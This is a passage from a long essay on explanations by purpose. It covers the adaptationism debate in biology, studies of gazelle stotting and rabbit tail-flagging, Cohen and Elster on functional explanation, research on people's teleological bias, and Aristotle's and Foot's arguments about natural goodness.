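- It may come from ancestors that lived differently. Darwin pointed out that the gaps between the bones of a young mammal's skull make birth easier, but that young birds and reptiles have them too, and they only have to get out of an egg.
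- The way bodies grow may produce it anyway. Many clams have chevron patterns that no animal can see, because the clams live buried or have an opaque covering over the shell. In one species, though, the chevrons form translucent windows that let in light for the algae living underneath.

Chance can even make the worse of two variants universal. Suppose two variants of a gene are equally common, and each copy of one of them lowers fitness by a fraction *s*. In a population of *N* breeding animals, the probability that the worse variant eventually replaces the better one is approximately

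1 / (1 + e^(2Ns)).

If *s* is 0.5% and there are 100 animals, the probability is 1 / (1 + e), or about 27%. With 1,000 animals, it is about one in 22,000. So finding that every animal on a small island has the same variant doesn't show that selection favored it.

### The stuffed bluebird

Gould and Lewontin admitted that biologists accept all these alternatives in principle, but complained that biologists rarely test them. In 1976 David Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near each of two nests while the resident male was away. He did this once before there were eggs and twice afterwards, ten days apart. The first time, the returning males attacked the model and were aggressive to their own mates. The next two times, they lost interest in the model and left their mates almost entirely alone. Barash reasoned that a male has most to lose from a rival before the eggs are laid, and concluded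 that the results fitted evolutionary theory.

Barash's results also fit the possibility that the males recognized the same dummy. To test this, Gould and Lewontin proposed showing the dummy to a male for the first time after his mate has laid. He should be fairly calm if Barash was right, but should attack it if the males in the original study had merely become familiar with the dummy.

Other researchers then repeated the experiment with a closely related species and found that males never attacked their mates. They suggested that replacement females might be scarcer in that species, so males could not risk driving off a mate, and declared both studies consistent with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin asked what good a theory is if it can't fail a careful test. Their criticism is a little unfair, because someone could test the suggestion by counting unmated females. But nobody had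 done so, and opposite results were still being counted as support for the same theory.

### Why biologists keep asking

Replying to critics in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, Mayr (1983) agreed that many published stories about adaptation were absurd. He blamed the habit of splitting animals into ever smaller traits, but defended the search for functions. He said that trying a second hypothesis when the first one fails is normal in every science. Researchers studying how birds navigate, for example, considered the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell, and nobody thought this was cheating. He also argued that the question "what is this for?" had led to most advances in physiology, and that without it we would probably still not know what the thymus or the pituitary gland does.

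Mayr's advice about chance is harder to accept. He said that a biologist can probably never prove that a trait arose by chance, but can establish that selection probably produced it by showing that selection would favor it. He therefore advised biologists to try every explanation by selection before attributing a trait to chance. Since people can always think of another use for a trait, biologists who follow this advice may never consider chance. Also, showing that selection would favor a trait mostly means showing that the trait is useful, and Gould and Lewontin said that this evidence was not enough.

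His example about fleas is better. Unrelated fleas that live on the same kind of mammal have often evolved similar bristles, suited to the stiffness and length of that mammal's hair. The match is close enough that a specialist can look at a new species of flea and correctly describe some features of its host. By-products and chance are unlikely to produce the same match in many separate lineages.

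Part of the dispute over adaptationism arises because the word refers to several views. In *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, Godfrey-Smith (2001) explains that an adaptationist may believe that selection has shaped most traits, that apparent design is the most important thing for biology to explain, or only that looking for adaptations is a good way to do research. Mayr's argument mainly depends on the third view, which could be true even if most traits turned out not to be adaptations.

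The American philosopher Daniel Dennett also defended it, first in 1983 and then in a 1995 book. He compared biologists to engineers taking apart an unfamiliar machine, who assume that each part has a job and learn something when the assumption fails. He also challenged the spandrel example. The spandrels are properly called pendentives, and builders had other ways to fill such corners, such as small arches that cut across them. Smooth pendentives are a good surface for mosaics, so the mosaics may be part of the reason for building them that way. Gould and Lewontin are still right that the corners aren't there for the evangelists, but they assumed that the surfaces were a by-product, and that needed checking as much as any claim about purpose.

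Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith, two British biologists who built mathematical models of behavior, offered a different defense in 1990, arguing that a model of the best possible behavior tests our understanding of an animal's circumstances, not whether the animal is perfect. Parker's work on dung flies is the usual example. A male that mates for longer fertilizes more of a female's eggs, but each extra minute adds less than the one before, and he could spend the time looking for another female. Parker measured how fertilization rises with time, and found that finding and guarding a female takes about 156 minutes. From these figures he calculated that a male should mate for 41 minutes, and the observed average was about 36 minutes.

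Unlike a story about what a trait is for, this prediction gave a number that could have been off by an hour. When such a model fails, its author can change the assumptions until it fits, a practice Gould and Lewontin criticized. The new assumptions then need testing on new data. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008) argues that biologists can use these models without accepting adaptationism. That seems fair, since the calculation for dung flies implies nothing about any other trait.

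### What a test needs

To show that something exists because of a useful effect, a researcher needs evidence for three claims:

1. The thing really has the effect, in the conditions where it normally occurs.
2. The proposed purpose predicts something that by-product, chance and rival purposes do not.
3. Some process connects the effect in the past to the thing's existence now.

People often show that a behaviour fits a proposed purpose without ruling out other explanations. Barash found that male mountain bluebirds were more aggressive towards a stuffed male near their nest before the eggs were laid than after, and concluded that the aggression protects them from raising another male's young. But he showed the same males the model repeatedly, so they may have learned that it was harmless. Gould and Lewontin suggested an experiment he had not done, which was to show males the model for the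 first time after the eggs were laid.

A claim about purpose also has to be open to disproof, as one of Herbert Spencer's was. In a story that Gould and Lewontin repeat, the Victorian philosopher told Francis Galton that the ridges on our fingertips protect the delicate openings of the sweat glands, which he assumed lay in the valleys between them. Galton replied that the argument was beautiful, but that the openings are on top of the ridges.

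### Why gazelles leap

Thomson's gazelles in East Africa stot, or leap with stiff legs, which makes them easier for a predator to see and uses time they could spend running away. Science Frontiers' *How The Cheetah Lost Its Stotts* (1986) reports at least 11 proposed explanations for stotting, and says that Tim Caro had seen gazelles do it more than 200 times, usually at a cheetah or at Caro himself.

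Caro's studies, published in 1986, are a good model because he worked out what each explanation predicted before choosing one. The table shows what four of these explanations predict about whether a lone gazelle should stot and which way a stotting gazelle should point its conspicuous white rump.

| If stotting is for | Should a lone gazelle stot? | Where should the rump point? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning other gazelles | No | Toward other gazelles |
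| Keeping the herd together | Yes, to attract others | Toward other gazelles |
| Confusing the predator with many leaping animals | No | Toward the predator |
| Discouraging the predator | Yes | Toward the predator |

Caro found that lone gazelles stot, and that stotting gazelles point their rumps at the predator. Only the last explanation predicts both. Adults stot while a predator is after them, which counts against the idea that stotting is play. Gazelles stop stotting when the predator comes within about 40 m, which counts against the idea that it is a fast way to escape. Cheetahs also gave up more often when a gazelle stotted, and at that time nobody had seen a cheetah catch a stotting gazelle.

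That leaves at least two ways a gazelle might discourage a predator. It might be showing that it has seen the predator, the explanation Caro favored, or that it is fit enough to escape. Showing that it has seen the predator should matter most to a cheetah, which relies on surprise. A display of fitness should matter most to wild dogs, which run their prey down over long distances whether or not it has seen them.

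In 1988 Clare FitzGibbon and John Fanshawe reported that gazelles were much more likely to stot at wild dogs than at cheetahs. The dogs picked out gazelles that were stotting at lower rates than the ones they ignored. Among the gazelles they chased, the ones that escaped were more likely to have stotted, and had stotted for longer, than the ones that died. Gazelles also stotted less in the dry season, when they were probably in poor condition.

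All of this favors the fitness explanation over the detection one, at least with dogs. But the samples were small. *antelope pronking* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013) calls the data scanty and the results barely significant, and still prefers the explanation that gazelles are showing they have seen the predator. More data of the same kind also wouldn't establish whether the dogs respond to stotting at all. A strong gazelle both stots more and runs faster, so the dogs might pick out weak animals by the way they run and ignore stotting. Researchers can't test this the way Tinbergen tested the effect of an eggshell, by moving it away from the nest, because they can't make a weak gazelle stot like a strong one.

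Biologists can partly get around this by comparing species. Caro's *Adaptive significance of antipredator behaviour in artiodactyls* looked at 17 kinds of behavior across 200 species of hoofed mammals to see whether each one occurs in the conditions where its supposed function would be useful. Biologists can sometimes also collect far more observations. Huang, Sparke and Caro (2025), in *The Adaptive Significance of Tail‐Flagging*, recorded 2,169 escapes by wild rabbits near Bristol, England, to find out why fleeing rabbits raise their tails and show the white underside. The rabbits were escaping from people, a stuffed fox, a stuffed marten and live buzzards.

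Huang and colleagues began with seven hypotheses. One was that a raised tail shows a predator that the rabbit has seen it. If so, rabbits should raise their tails more often at a fox, which stalks, than at a marten, which chases. They rejected that hypothesis and two others. Before a rabbit runs, the tail seems to warn other rabbits, and once it is running there is some evidence that the tail discourages pursuit. The tail may therefore serve different purposes a few seconds apart. The 2,169 escapes are weaker evidence than the same number of independent observations would be, because the researchers counted only a little over 450 rabbits, and many of them must have escaped repeatedly.

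A study's design can also determine which explanation it supports. Huang and Caro (2023), in *Outstanding issues in the study of antipredator defenses*, discuss ten studies of why lizards wave their tails. The three that supported the idea that waving is a signal to discourage pursuit all used people walking toward lizards. Most of those that supported the idea that waving draws bites to the tail, which many lizards can survive losing, put lizards in enclosures with snakes. Because a person walking toward a lizard doesn't try to bite it, the studies that used people could hardly have found evidence that waving draws bites to the tail.

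### Rain ceremonies

Claims about the purpose of a custom are harder to test than claims about the purpose of a body part such as a tail, because people have purposes of their own. In 1949 the American sociologist Robert Merton distinguished *manifest* functions, effects that participants intend and recognize, from *latent* functions, which they neither intend nor recognize. His best-known example is the Hopi ceremonies for rain. The ceremonies don't produce rain, but Merton pointed out that they bring scattered members of the group together for a common activity, which may strengthen the group.

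This is good advice about where to look, but it doesn't explain why the Hopi hold the ceremonies. The wish for rain does explain it, even though the ceremonies don't bring rain, much as the fear of spirits explains amulets. Nobody intends the latent function, so it can explain the ceremonies only if some other process connects it to them. Merton warned against assuming that every custom does something vital, or that no other custom could do the same job. Hempel made the second point about hearts and other pumps.

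### Cohen's consequence laws

Karl Marx's theory of history depends heavily on explanations of this kind. Marx held that a society's productive forces (its tools, skills and knowledge) explain its economic structure, meaning who controls work and property. But he also said that the structure affects how the forces grow. Capitalism, for example, made industry expand enormously, so each seems to explain the other.

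G. A. Cohen, a Canadian philosopher who worked in Britain, offered a way out in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). On Cohen's reading, a society has a certain economic structure *because* that structure promotes the growth of its productive forces. Such an explanation relies on what Cohen called a consequence law, which says roughly:

If E would bring about F, then E comes about.

Suppose larger factories would be cheaper to run in some industry, and factories there then grow larger. The fact that larger factories would be cheaper is already true while the existing ones are small, so no later event has to cause an earlier one.

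Cohen claimed that we can have good evidence for a consequence law without knowing the mechanism behind it. Before Darwin, people could see that animals' traits tend to suit their way of life, and could reasonably believe that this was no accident. The mechanism might be somebody's intention, competition, or something else. Finding it would improve the explanation, but Cohen thought that we could accept the explanation without it.

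### Elster's objection

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster thought this far too permissive. In several works from 1979 on, Elster set out what it takes for a benefit to explain an institution that nobody designed to provide it. Slightly simplified, the conditions are:

1. The institution has the effect.
2. The effect benefits some group.
3. The people who produce the effect don't intend it.
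4. The group that benefits doesn't recognize where the benefit comes from.
5. The effect keeps the institution going, through a causal loop that passes through that group.

The third and fourth conditions exclude ordinary intentions, which explain things well enough by themselves. Most of the disagreement concerns the fifth. Elster's favorite example that might meet it comes from economics. Firms set prices by rules of thumb without knowing which rules are best. Firms that happen to have good rules make money and grow, while others go bankrupt or get bought, so the good rules spread even if no manager understands them. Elster found very few convincing cases outside economics, and thought that Marxists often pointed to a benefit for capitalists and gave no further argument.

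Elster argued that without a loop, a consequence law could be true and explain nothing. Suppose religion exists in every society where it would calm popular unrest. Hardship might both make people restless and lead them to seek comfort in religion. The law would then be true, but religion's calming effect would have played no part in why religion exists in those societies.

Cohen could answer that this is a problem for every causal claim, and that we can address it by looking for societies with hardship and no unrest, or unrest and no hardship. That is correct in principle. Doctors were right to believe that aspirin relieved pain for some seventy years before anyone worked out how. But doctors can give aspirin to some patients and not to others, as often as they like. There have been only a few changes from one economic system to another, and they influenced each other. Claims about them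 therefore have to rest mainly on evidence of a mechanism, so in practice Elster's standard is the one to use for history, even if Cohen is right about the logic.

### Aztec sacrifice

Gould and Lewontin discuss Aztec human sacrifice, an institution on which both standards can be tried. In 1977 the anthropologist Michael Harner proposed that the Aztecs practiced it because they were short of meat. People of high rank often ate the victims' limbs. On Harner's view, the myths and rituals were an unconscious cover for a need for protein.

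To meet Cohen's standard, there would have to be a law that societies take up human sacrifice and cannibalism when this would relieve a serious shortage of meat. Even if that law were true, it would explain the Aztec practice only if the Aztecs met its condition, which they don't seem to. Harner used a very high estimate of 250,000 victims a year among the 25 million people of central Mexico. If each victim provided 15 kg of meat, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be 150 grams per person per year, about one modest steak. If only the top 2% ate it, each of them would have got 7.5 kg, but Gould and Lewontin report that these people already had enough. Many experts also doubted that protein was scarce.

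Elster's standard raises the separate problem of how the meat could have kept the sacrifices going. A defender could say that warriors took more captives because they looked forward to eating them. That would be an ordinary motive rather than a hidden function, and it needs evidence about what warriors wanted. If nobody was aware of the benefit, the explanation needs some other way for better-fed nobles to lead to more sacrifices, and it is hard to think of one.

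The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that Aztec sacrifice was part of a whole religious and political order, and that it helped to maintain social ranks and the tribute that cities paid. Here a feedback loop is easier to find. If sacrifices frightened other cities into paying, and the tribute paid for more wars and ceremonies, the practice would have supported itself. Spanish chroniclers say that Aztec rulers invited enemy lords to watch, so the rulers probably knew the effect sacrifices had, and the explanation would again be an intention. Historians could test this explanation by checking whether cities whose lords had watched were slower to rebel.

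Sahlins also thought that each new ruler had to outdo the last one's sacrifices, and that this was beginning to exhaust the empire's resources. If so, rulers' rivalry with their predecessors could have kept the practice growing while it did the Aztecs more and more harm.

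## Experiments on the human preference for purposes

Spinoza thought that people see purposes in nature because they know their own wants but not the causes of things. Since the 1990s psychologists have found that many people accept purposes for rocks, rivers and the sun, but disagree among themselves about why.

### Pointy rocks

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by the psychologist Deborah Kelemen. In *Why Are Rocks Pointy?* (1999), Kelemen showed American schoolchildren pictures of prehistoric animals and of natural objects from the places where the animals lived. To explain why a rock was pointy, each child chose between a physical answer, that bits of stuff had piled up over a long time, and a purpose. For some children, the purpose was to keep animals from sitting on the rocks and smashing them. For others, it was to let itchy animals scratch themselves.

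Kelemen tested 16 children in each of three grades and 16 undergraduates. She then repeated the study with new participants, who first received a short lesson on how clouds form that never mentioned purposes. The table shows how often each group chose the purpose-based explanation for nonliving things.

| Group | Average age | No lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grade | 7 | 71% | 68% |
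| Second grade | 8 | 75% | 72% |
| Fourth grade | 10 | 57% | 44% |
| Undergraduates | Adult | 11% | 11% |

The lesson made no statistically significant difference. But the ten-year-olds chose the purpose about half the time overall, as they would have by guessing. Without the lesson, they favored purposes that served animals (69%) but not ones that served the rock itself (44%). The evidence for a general preference comes from the seven- and eight-year-olds.

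The physical answer was also poor, since many rocks are pointy because they broke or wore away. Children could give their own answer, but a seven-year-old may not know a better one.

Kelemen's explanation starts with infants, who by about 12 months expect people and animals to pursue goals. Most of the objects around them, such as spoons and diapers, are there for somebody to use. Children then assume that objects whose origins they don't understand also have a purpose. They don't seem to learn this from their parents' answers. Kelemen, Callanan and colleagues (2005), in *Why things happen*, interviewed Mexican-descent mothers about their preschoolers' questions over two weeks. Most of the questions could be read as requests for either a cause or a purpose, and parents generally answered with a cause.

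### Rushed students and rushed scientists

Adults reject most explanations that give rocks a purpose, but doing so may take effort. In 2009 Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset asked undergraduates to judge whether statements were good explanations, and gave some of them only a few seconds for each. The rushed students accepted more unwarranted explanations by purpose than the others did, but made no more mistakes on the control statements.

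Kelemen, Rottman and Seston then tested physicists, chemists and geologists in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013). The scientists accepted fewer false purposes than students, but they too accepted more when they had to hurry. Humanities professors did about as well as the scientists. Long education seems to help people reject false purposes, but a career in science adds little.

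The effect has held up. Davenport and Coley (2025), in *Means to an end*, gave 157 students nine false statements about purposes. Students who had to answer within two seconds accepted 5.86 of them on average, and students who had to wait ten seconds accepted 4.52, a moderate difference of a little over half a standard deviation. But the students who had time to think still accepted half of the statements, so most of their errors can't be due to haste, and many of these students probably believed the statements.

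Kelemen and her colleagues conclude that people explain things by purpose by default, and that education suppresses this tendency but never removes it. They also cite studies of Alzheimer's disease, which damages people's knowledge of how things work. In *Teleological Explanation in Alzheimer's Disease*, Lombrozo and Zaitchik (2006) asked ten questions of 17 patients, 12 healthy people of similar age and 12 young adults. When asked why the sun is so bright, for example, participants could answer that chemical reactions produce its light (the reactions are actually nuclear) or that animals and plants need enough light to survive. Patients chose explanations by purpose more often than the other groups, especially for things like the sun and mountains.

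The patients reliably chose purposes for things like cars and eyes, so they weren't guessing throughout. The 2006 report left open whether they preferred purposes for the sun and mountains or were undecided. In the full study, *Inferring design* (2007), Lombrozo, Kelemen and Zaitchik concluded that the patients preferred purposes.

Children and patients lack knowledge of causes, so their answers show at most that people turn to purposes when they don't know the causes. The claim that education suppresses a default preference for purposes rests mainly on the scientists, because only they clearly knew the causes and still made the mistake.

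Their mistakes may have a simpler explanation. A hurried reader of "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" may check that trees produce oxygen and that animals breathe it, and pass over "so that". A control statement such as "animals grow ears because they need to smell things" doesn't test for this, because ears don't smell things, so one of its facts is wrong.

### Other countries

The preference for purposes may not come only from growing up among people who believe in a creator. Kelemen (2003), in *British and American children's preferences for teleo-functional explanations of the natural world*, found it in both British and American children, though Britain is much less religious. It persisted when she told the children that adults explain natural things physically. Rottman and colleagues (2017) found that Chinese adults also accept more unwarranted explanations by purpose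 when they are in a hurry.

Schooling seems to affect the preference for purposes more than age does. In *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation*, Casler and Kelemen (2008) found that Roma adults in Romania who had little schooling accepted explanations by purpose for nonliving natural things much as children do.

A 2016 study by Sánchez Tapia and colleagues found that people in a Quechua-speaking region of Peru gave purposes for the traits and actions of living things less often than Americans did. Children also gave them less often than adults did. Both differences are the opposite of what we would expect if purposes were simply people's default explanation before schooling. Perhaps Americans learn at school that body parts have functions.

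### What the questions may be measuring

In 1992 the psychologist Frank Keil asked children why plants are green and why emeralds are green. Second graders preferred a purpose for the plant and a physical answer for the emerald, which suggests that children are selective about what they explain by purpose. Kelemen objected that Keil had worded the purposes with phrases such as "it helps there be more of them", and people normally talk about helping living things. When she used a neutral "so that" instead, the selectivity disappeared. This is a good objection to Keil, but it also shows that a few words can change what children seem to believe.

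*Teleological reasoning about nature* (2013), by ojalehto, Waxman and Medin, suggests instead that people who say clouds are for raining are describing how living things relate to their surroundings, rather than how clouds came to exist. To a bird, for example, a pine tree is a home. They also point out two oddities in Kelemen's account. Infants can tell animals from artifacts, so it would be strange for schoolchildren to start confusing them. And many Indigenous people know far more about local plants and animals than most Western graduates do, yet the theory implies that they misunderstand nature.

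Their account predicts that people, whether or not they believe in a designer, will accept several purposes for the same thing, depending on whose point of view they take. It works well for clouds and trees, but it is worse at explaining why Kelemen's first graders often said that rocks are pointy to protect *themselves*. Kelemen also found that children tend to give purposes to the things they think somebody made, which suggests that at least some children have a designer in mind.

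The pine tree example is stronger than ojalehto and colleagues need. Birds that live in pines eat harmful insects and spread the seeds, and pines do badly in places the birds have left. So pines may grow where they do partly because birds can live in them, which is an ordinary causal explanation that cites a useful effect.

### Wings, fur and fit

I think the most useful of the rival accounts is *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2018), which proposes that people judge a purpose by how well a thing's structure suits the supposed use. "Butterflies have wings for flying" immediately sounds right because wings suit flying, but people reject the claim that animals grow fur to smell things, even when rushed, because fur is useless for smelling.

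In five experiments with 852 people, participants were more likely to accept a false purpose when the fit was good, with or without time pressure. This explains why hurried people accept that trees produce oxygen for animals but still reject the silly statements. The explanation is compatible with a belief in design but doesn't require one.

A structure's good fit to a use is reasonable evidence that the use is its purpose, because structures seldom suit a complicated use by accident. But fit can mislead. Earthworms' tunnels are excellent for letting air into the soil, though worms dig them to find food and avoid the sun.

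Liquin and Lombrozo also found that people who know what a thing is for pay less attention to its mechanism when they judge an explanation. Bacon had made a similar complaint, that explaining eyelashes by their purpose discouraged people from looking for their physical causes. Paying less attention to mechanisms saves effort in everyday life, since someone can set an alarm clock without knowing how it works.

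### Surprise and random events

People also find purposes in events. A standard questionnaire asks, for example, whether a power cut that forced you to do a big job by hand might have happened so that you would get a pay raise. Ongchoco, Castiello and Corlett (2023), in *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations*, asked whether people who say yes do so because they reason badly or because they learn differently.

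They used an effect called *blocking*, which Leon Kamin reported in rats in 1969. A rat that has learned that a tone predicts a shock learns little about a light that later comes on with the tone, because the shock no longer surprises it. In the standard model of such learning,

change in a cue's strength = learning rate × (outcome − what all the cues together predicted).

Suppose you have learned that mangoes cause an allergic reaction, and you expect one with strength 0.9, where 1 is certainty. You eat mango and banana together and get the reaction. With a learning rate of 0.3, your expectation of a reaction to banana rises by only 0.3 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.03. If you had expected a reaction to mango with strength 0.4, your expectation for banana would rise by 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18, and you would begin to suspect the banana even though it is harmless.

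Ongchoco and colleagues ran a food-allergy task of this kind with 600 people. In one version, participants first learned a rule that two allergenic foods together cause a stronger reaction, so they could work out that the extra food was harmless. In the other, they could learn only from associations. Without the rule, people who saw more purpose in random events showed weaker blocking. With the rule, the relationship was weaker and not statistically significant. Ongchoco and colleagues infer that such people get too large a surprise signal from events that should not surprise them, and so give meaning to coincidences.

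People who found more purpose in random events also tended to report more distress from delusion-like ideas. The correlation was 0.52 among the first 200 participants but only 0.20 among the next 400. These correlations account for about 27% and 4% of the variation, so the first estimate was probably much too high. The researchers did not measure belief in conspiracy theories. In 2018 Pascal Wagner-Egger and colleagues reported that people who accept purposes in nature are somewhat more likely to believe in conspiracies. None of this shows that one belief causes the other, and a questionnaire about power cuts may not measure the same tendency as one about rocks.

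### Teaching natural selection

Kelemen suggested that the preference for purposes helps explain why so many people think natural selection aims at something. In 2017 Elizabeth Barnes and colleagues studied students in a course on evolutionary medicine. Students who accepted fewer unwarranted explanations by purpose at the start learned more about natural selection. Whether they accepted evolution at the start made no clear difference to how much they learned.

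*Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education* (Kampourakis, 2020) argues that students need not stop explaining traits by purpose, because natural selection also explains a trait by what it does. The error is to assume design. "Giraffes have long necks for reaching leaves" can be shorthand for the fact that longer necks helped earlier giraffes to eat and breed, but it is false if it means that giraffes grew long necks because they needed them. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* (2024) gives a similarly ambiguous example, that the coronavirus spreads so that it can replicate and survive. The virus has no such aim, but variants that spread better left more copies of themselves.

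Explicit teaching seems to help. In 2014 Kelemen and colleagues read five- to eight-year-olds a picture book about imaginary animals whose trunks become thinner over generations, after the insects they eat move underground. Many of the children could then explain adaptation in a new species, and they still could three months later. In 2022 Jason Wingert and colleagues reported that a college course that directly challenged explanations by design reduced students' acceptance of such explanations and improved their understanding of selection, relative to a comparison course. Students weren't randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

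Davenport and Coley found a similar effect, though they had predicted the opposite. To make some students more inclined to see purposes, they had them read a short text about proper and improper uses of purpose and then explain the purpose of things like candle wicks. Those students accepted an average of 4.66 of the nine false statements, while the others accepted 5.55. Because the result was unexpected, someone should repeat the experiment before teachers rely on it.

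### When to trust the intuition

Researchers choose the statements in these experiments because they are tempting and false, so accepting 65% of them doesn't mean a student is wrong about 65% of purposes. The same student is probably right about what eyes and kettles are for and why people go to the barber.

How far to trust a good fit between a thing and a proposed purpose depends on the kind of thing. Suppose, for illustration, that a good fit is nine times as likely if the thing exists for that purpose as if it doesn't. If half of all proposed purposes for body parts were correct, the odds that one with a good fit was correct would be 9 to 1, or 90%. If only one in 1,000 proposed purposes for rock formations were correct, the odds would be 9 to 999, or about 0.9%. The intuition would feel the same in both cases, but it is far more reliable for body parts because natural selection preserves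 parts for what they do, and nothing comparable happens to rocks.

Adults seem to understand this when they know the history. In *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, Lombrozo and Carey (2006) found that people accepted a purpose only if the useful effect had helped bring the thing about. Many also required that it had done so through a general, predictable process. The first requirement is close to Larry Wright's analysis of function. On this evidence, adults go wrong about purposes mostly because they are mistaken about how something came to exist, or don't think to ask about it.

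A bias toward an explanation makes the feeling that it is right weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the explanation false. People who see faces in clouds are still right when they see faces on people. Someone who would say that hearts are for something whether or not it was true needs another reason to believe it, and there are plenty. Harvey's measurements showed what the heart does, and the deaths of babies with heart defects before modern surgery show how selection could have preserved it for doing that.

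## From what a thing is for to what is good

Anyone who knows that the heart is for pumping blood can tell a good heart from a bad one. Philosophers since Aristotle have hoped to reach conclusions about human life in the same way, by asking what people, or their parts, are for.

### Good knives and good burglars

In *Good and Evil*, the British philosopher Peter Geach (1956) explained why the simple cases work. One person can see that something is red while a color-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, and together they can conclude that it is a red car. They couldn't discover that it is a good car by combining separate observations that it is good and that it is a car, because the standard for "good" depends on the noun. The same is true of "big", since a big flea isn't a big animal.

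So a good knife and a good stomach need not have anything in common. Geach compared "good" to "the square of". No single multiplier turns every number into its square, because squaring 2 doubles it and squaring 3 triples it, but each number still has a definite square. Similarly, someone who knows what knives are for can say what makes a knife good.

Geach thought that calling something good of its kind describes it without recommending it. A person who doesn't care about cricket can learn what a good batting wicket is, and calling a man a good burglar is not praise.

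In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated how an evaluation can follow from a fact by inferring that a watch is bad from the fact that it is inaccurate. Vallicella, in *After MacIntyre*, objects that this assumes a further premise, that every inaccurate watch is a bad watch. MacIntyre can answer that anyone who knows what watches are for already accepts that premise. That seems right about watches, but an argument about people would need a similar premise, and it is much harder to find one that everybody accepts.

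### Whether a standard gives a reason

A blunt knife is a bad knife, but a parent choosing a knife for a toddler has a reason to prefer a blunt one. Heart patients usually have a reason to want treatment because they want to live, not because their hearts fall short of a standard. Geach agreed that calling something a good knife influences only people who happen to want a knife. He thought human action was an exception, because nobody can avoid choosing how to act, so calling a way of acting good or bad must matter to everyone.

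This argument is too quick, because a burglar also has to choose how to act but may not care whether his choice is good by the standards for human beings. Geach admitted that he did not see clearly how desire and goodness are related.

The British philosopher Philippa Foot once drew the opposite conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she argued in 1972 that morality resembles etiquette in one respect. Someone who breaks the rules of etiquette is rude even if he doesn't care about manners, but the rules then give him no reason to behave differently. Likewise, a man who rejects morality "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". Foot later gave up this view.

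### Aristotle's function argument

Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people want happiness for its own sake and never for the sake of anything else. By happiness he means living well and doing well, not a pleasant feeling. He concedes that calling it the chief good sounds like a platitude, so he tries to say more by asking what the function of a human being is. The Greek word, *ergon*, means a thing's work or characteristic activity, and doesn't imply that anyone made humans for a purpose. In the translation by W. D. Ross, Aristotle's argument runs roughly as follows:

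1. If something has a function, its good lies in performing that function well.
2. Human beings have a function.
3. The function must be peculiar to humans, so it can't be growth, which plants share, or perception, which animals share.
4. What remains is activity that follows reason.
5. A good member of a kind does well what any member does, as a good lyre-player plays the lyre well.
6. To do something well is to do it with the appropriate excellence, or virtue.
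7. So the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, over a complete life.

Aristotle supports the second premise by asking whether carpenters and tanners could have functions while human beings have none, and by pointing out that eyes, hands and feet have functions too. But carpentry is a job that a person can give up, and a whole needn't have a function just because its parts do. A crowd, for example, has no function even though everyone in it has a working heart.

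The best reply is that an organ has a function because it contributes to something the whole animal does. If eyes and hands have functions, they must serve some activity of the person, and Aristotle can say that this activity is living a human life. But this doesn't show which activity matters most, and if functions come from selection, the obvious candidate is reproduction.

The third premise is the weakest. In *Morality* (1972), the philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out that humans also differ from other animals in making fire, having sex regardless of the season and killing things for fun. Nobody thinks we should do these things as much as possible. Aristotle also can't consistently rely on uniqueness, because he thought gods reason too.

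Aristotle's defenders reply that reason changes how people do everything else. Like a horse, a person eats and sees, but she can also decide to fast or doubt what she sees. On this view, reason makes a life human in a way that lighting fires doesn't. This is a better argument for choosing reason, but it replaces the process of elimination that Aristotle used.

Another objection, which Peter Glassen raised in 1957, is that Aristotle confuses being a good human with what is good *for* a human. A good plow horse may have a miserable life. The reply is that plowing is a job the horse does for someone else, while living isn't a job, so living well could be the same thing as having one's life go well. But a person can be just and still suffer terribly, and Aristotle says that nobody would call such a person happy except to defend a thesis at all costs.

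The argument also doesn't establish which traits are virtues. An embezzler may reason brilliantly, so reasoning well doesn't guarantee justice. Aristotle calls his conclusion an outline, and he needs the rest of the book to argue for courage and justice.

### Natural goodness

Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001) is the best-known modern version of the idea. She bases it on an account of living things by her student Michael Thompson, who began with the sentences in field guides, such as "bobcats have four legs". This sentence is still true if a particular bobcat has three legs, and that bobcat is defective.

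Such sentences aren't statements about most members of a species, either. Eckert (2025) cites Elizabeth Anscombe's example that human beings have 32 teeth, which is true although many people have fewer. Thompson adds that if bobcats have one feature and bobcats have another, then bobcats have both. Suppose a guide lists 20 features, each found independently in 90% of bobcats. Only about 12% would have all 20, yet the guide would describe the bobcat correctly.

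In *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, Thompson argues that we can't describe an organism as alive without some idea of its kind. Cell division, for example, is reproduction in a bacterium but part of growth in a condor. On this view, our description of an organism already contains the standard by which we judge it.

Foot saw that not every typical feature sets a standard. A blue tit can live well without its blue patch, while a peacock with a poor tail can't attract a mate. So she counted only features that play a part in the development, self-maintenance or reproduction of that kind of creature. Deer escape predators by running, so a slow deer is defective, even if a faster one happens to run into a trap. Levy (2009) notes that the defect needn't harm the individual that has it. A honeybee that doesn't dance, or a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't hunt, is defective even though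 the harm falls on others.

Foot then applied the same pattern to people:

1. Human beings depend on each other, and can't get on without practices such as promising.
2. Those practices work only if people treat a promise, or another person's need, as a reason to act.
3. So someone who doesn't is defective in will, as a nearsighted person is defective in sight.

This also changed her view about reasons. In 1972 she had assumed that a person's reasons depend on their desires or interests, and asked whether morality could supply any reasons. Later she argued that responding to justice and to other people's needs is part of reasoning well as a human being. She discussed a farm boy from the Sudetenland who let the Nazis execute him rather than join the SS. Foot thought we should reject any theory of rationality that makes his choice look irrational.

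A man who doesn't care about promises may answer that being called "defective" gives him no more reason to change than being called "rude" did. Foot can reply that he has a reason but fails to see it, as a deaf man fails to hear a bell. This reply is consistent, but it works only if his indifference is a defect.

### What selection favors

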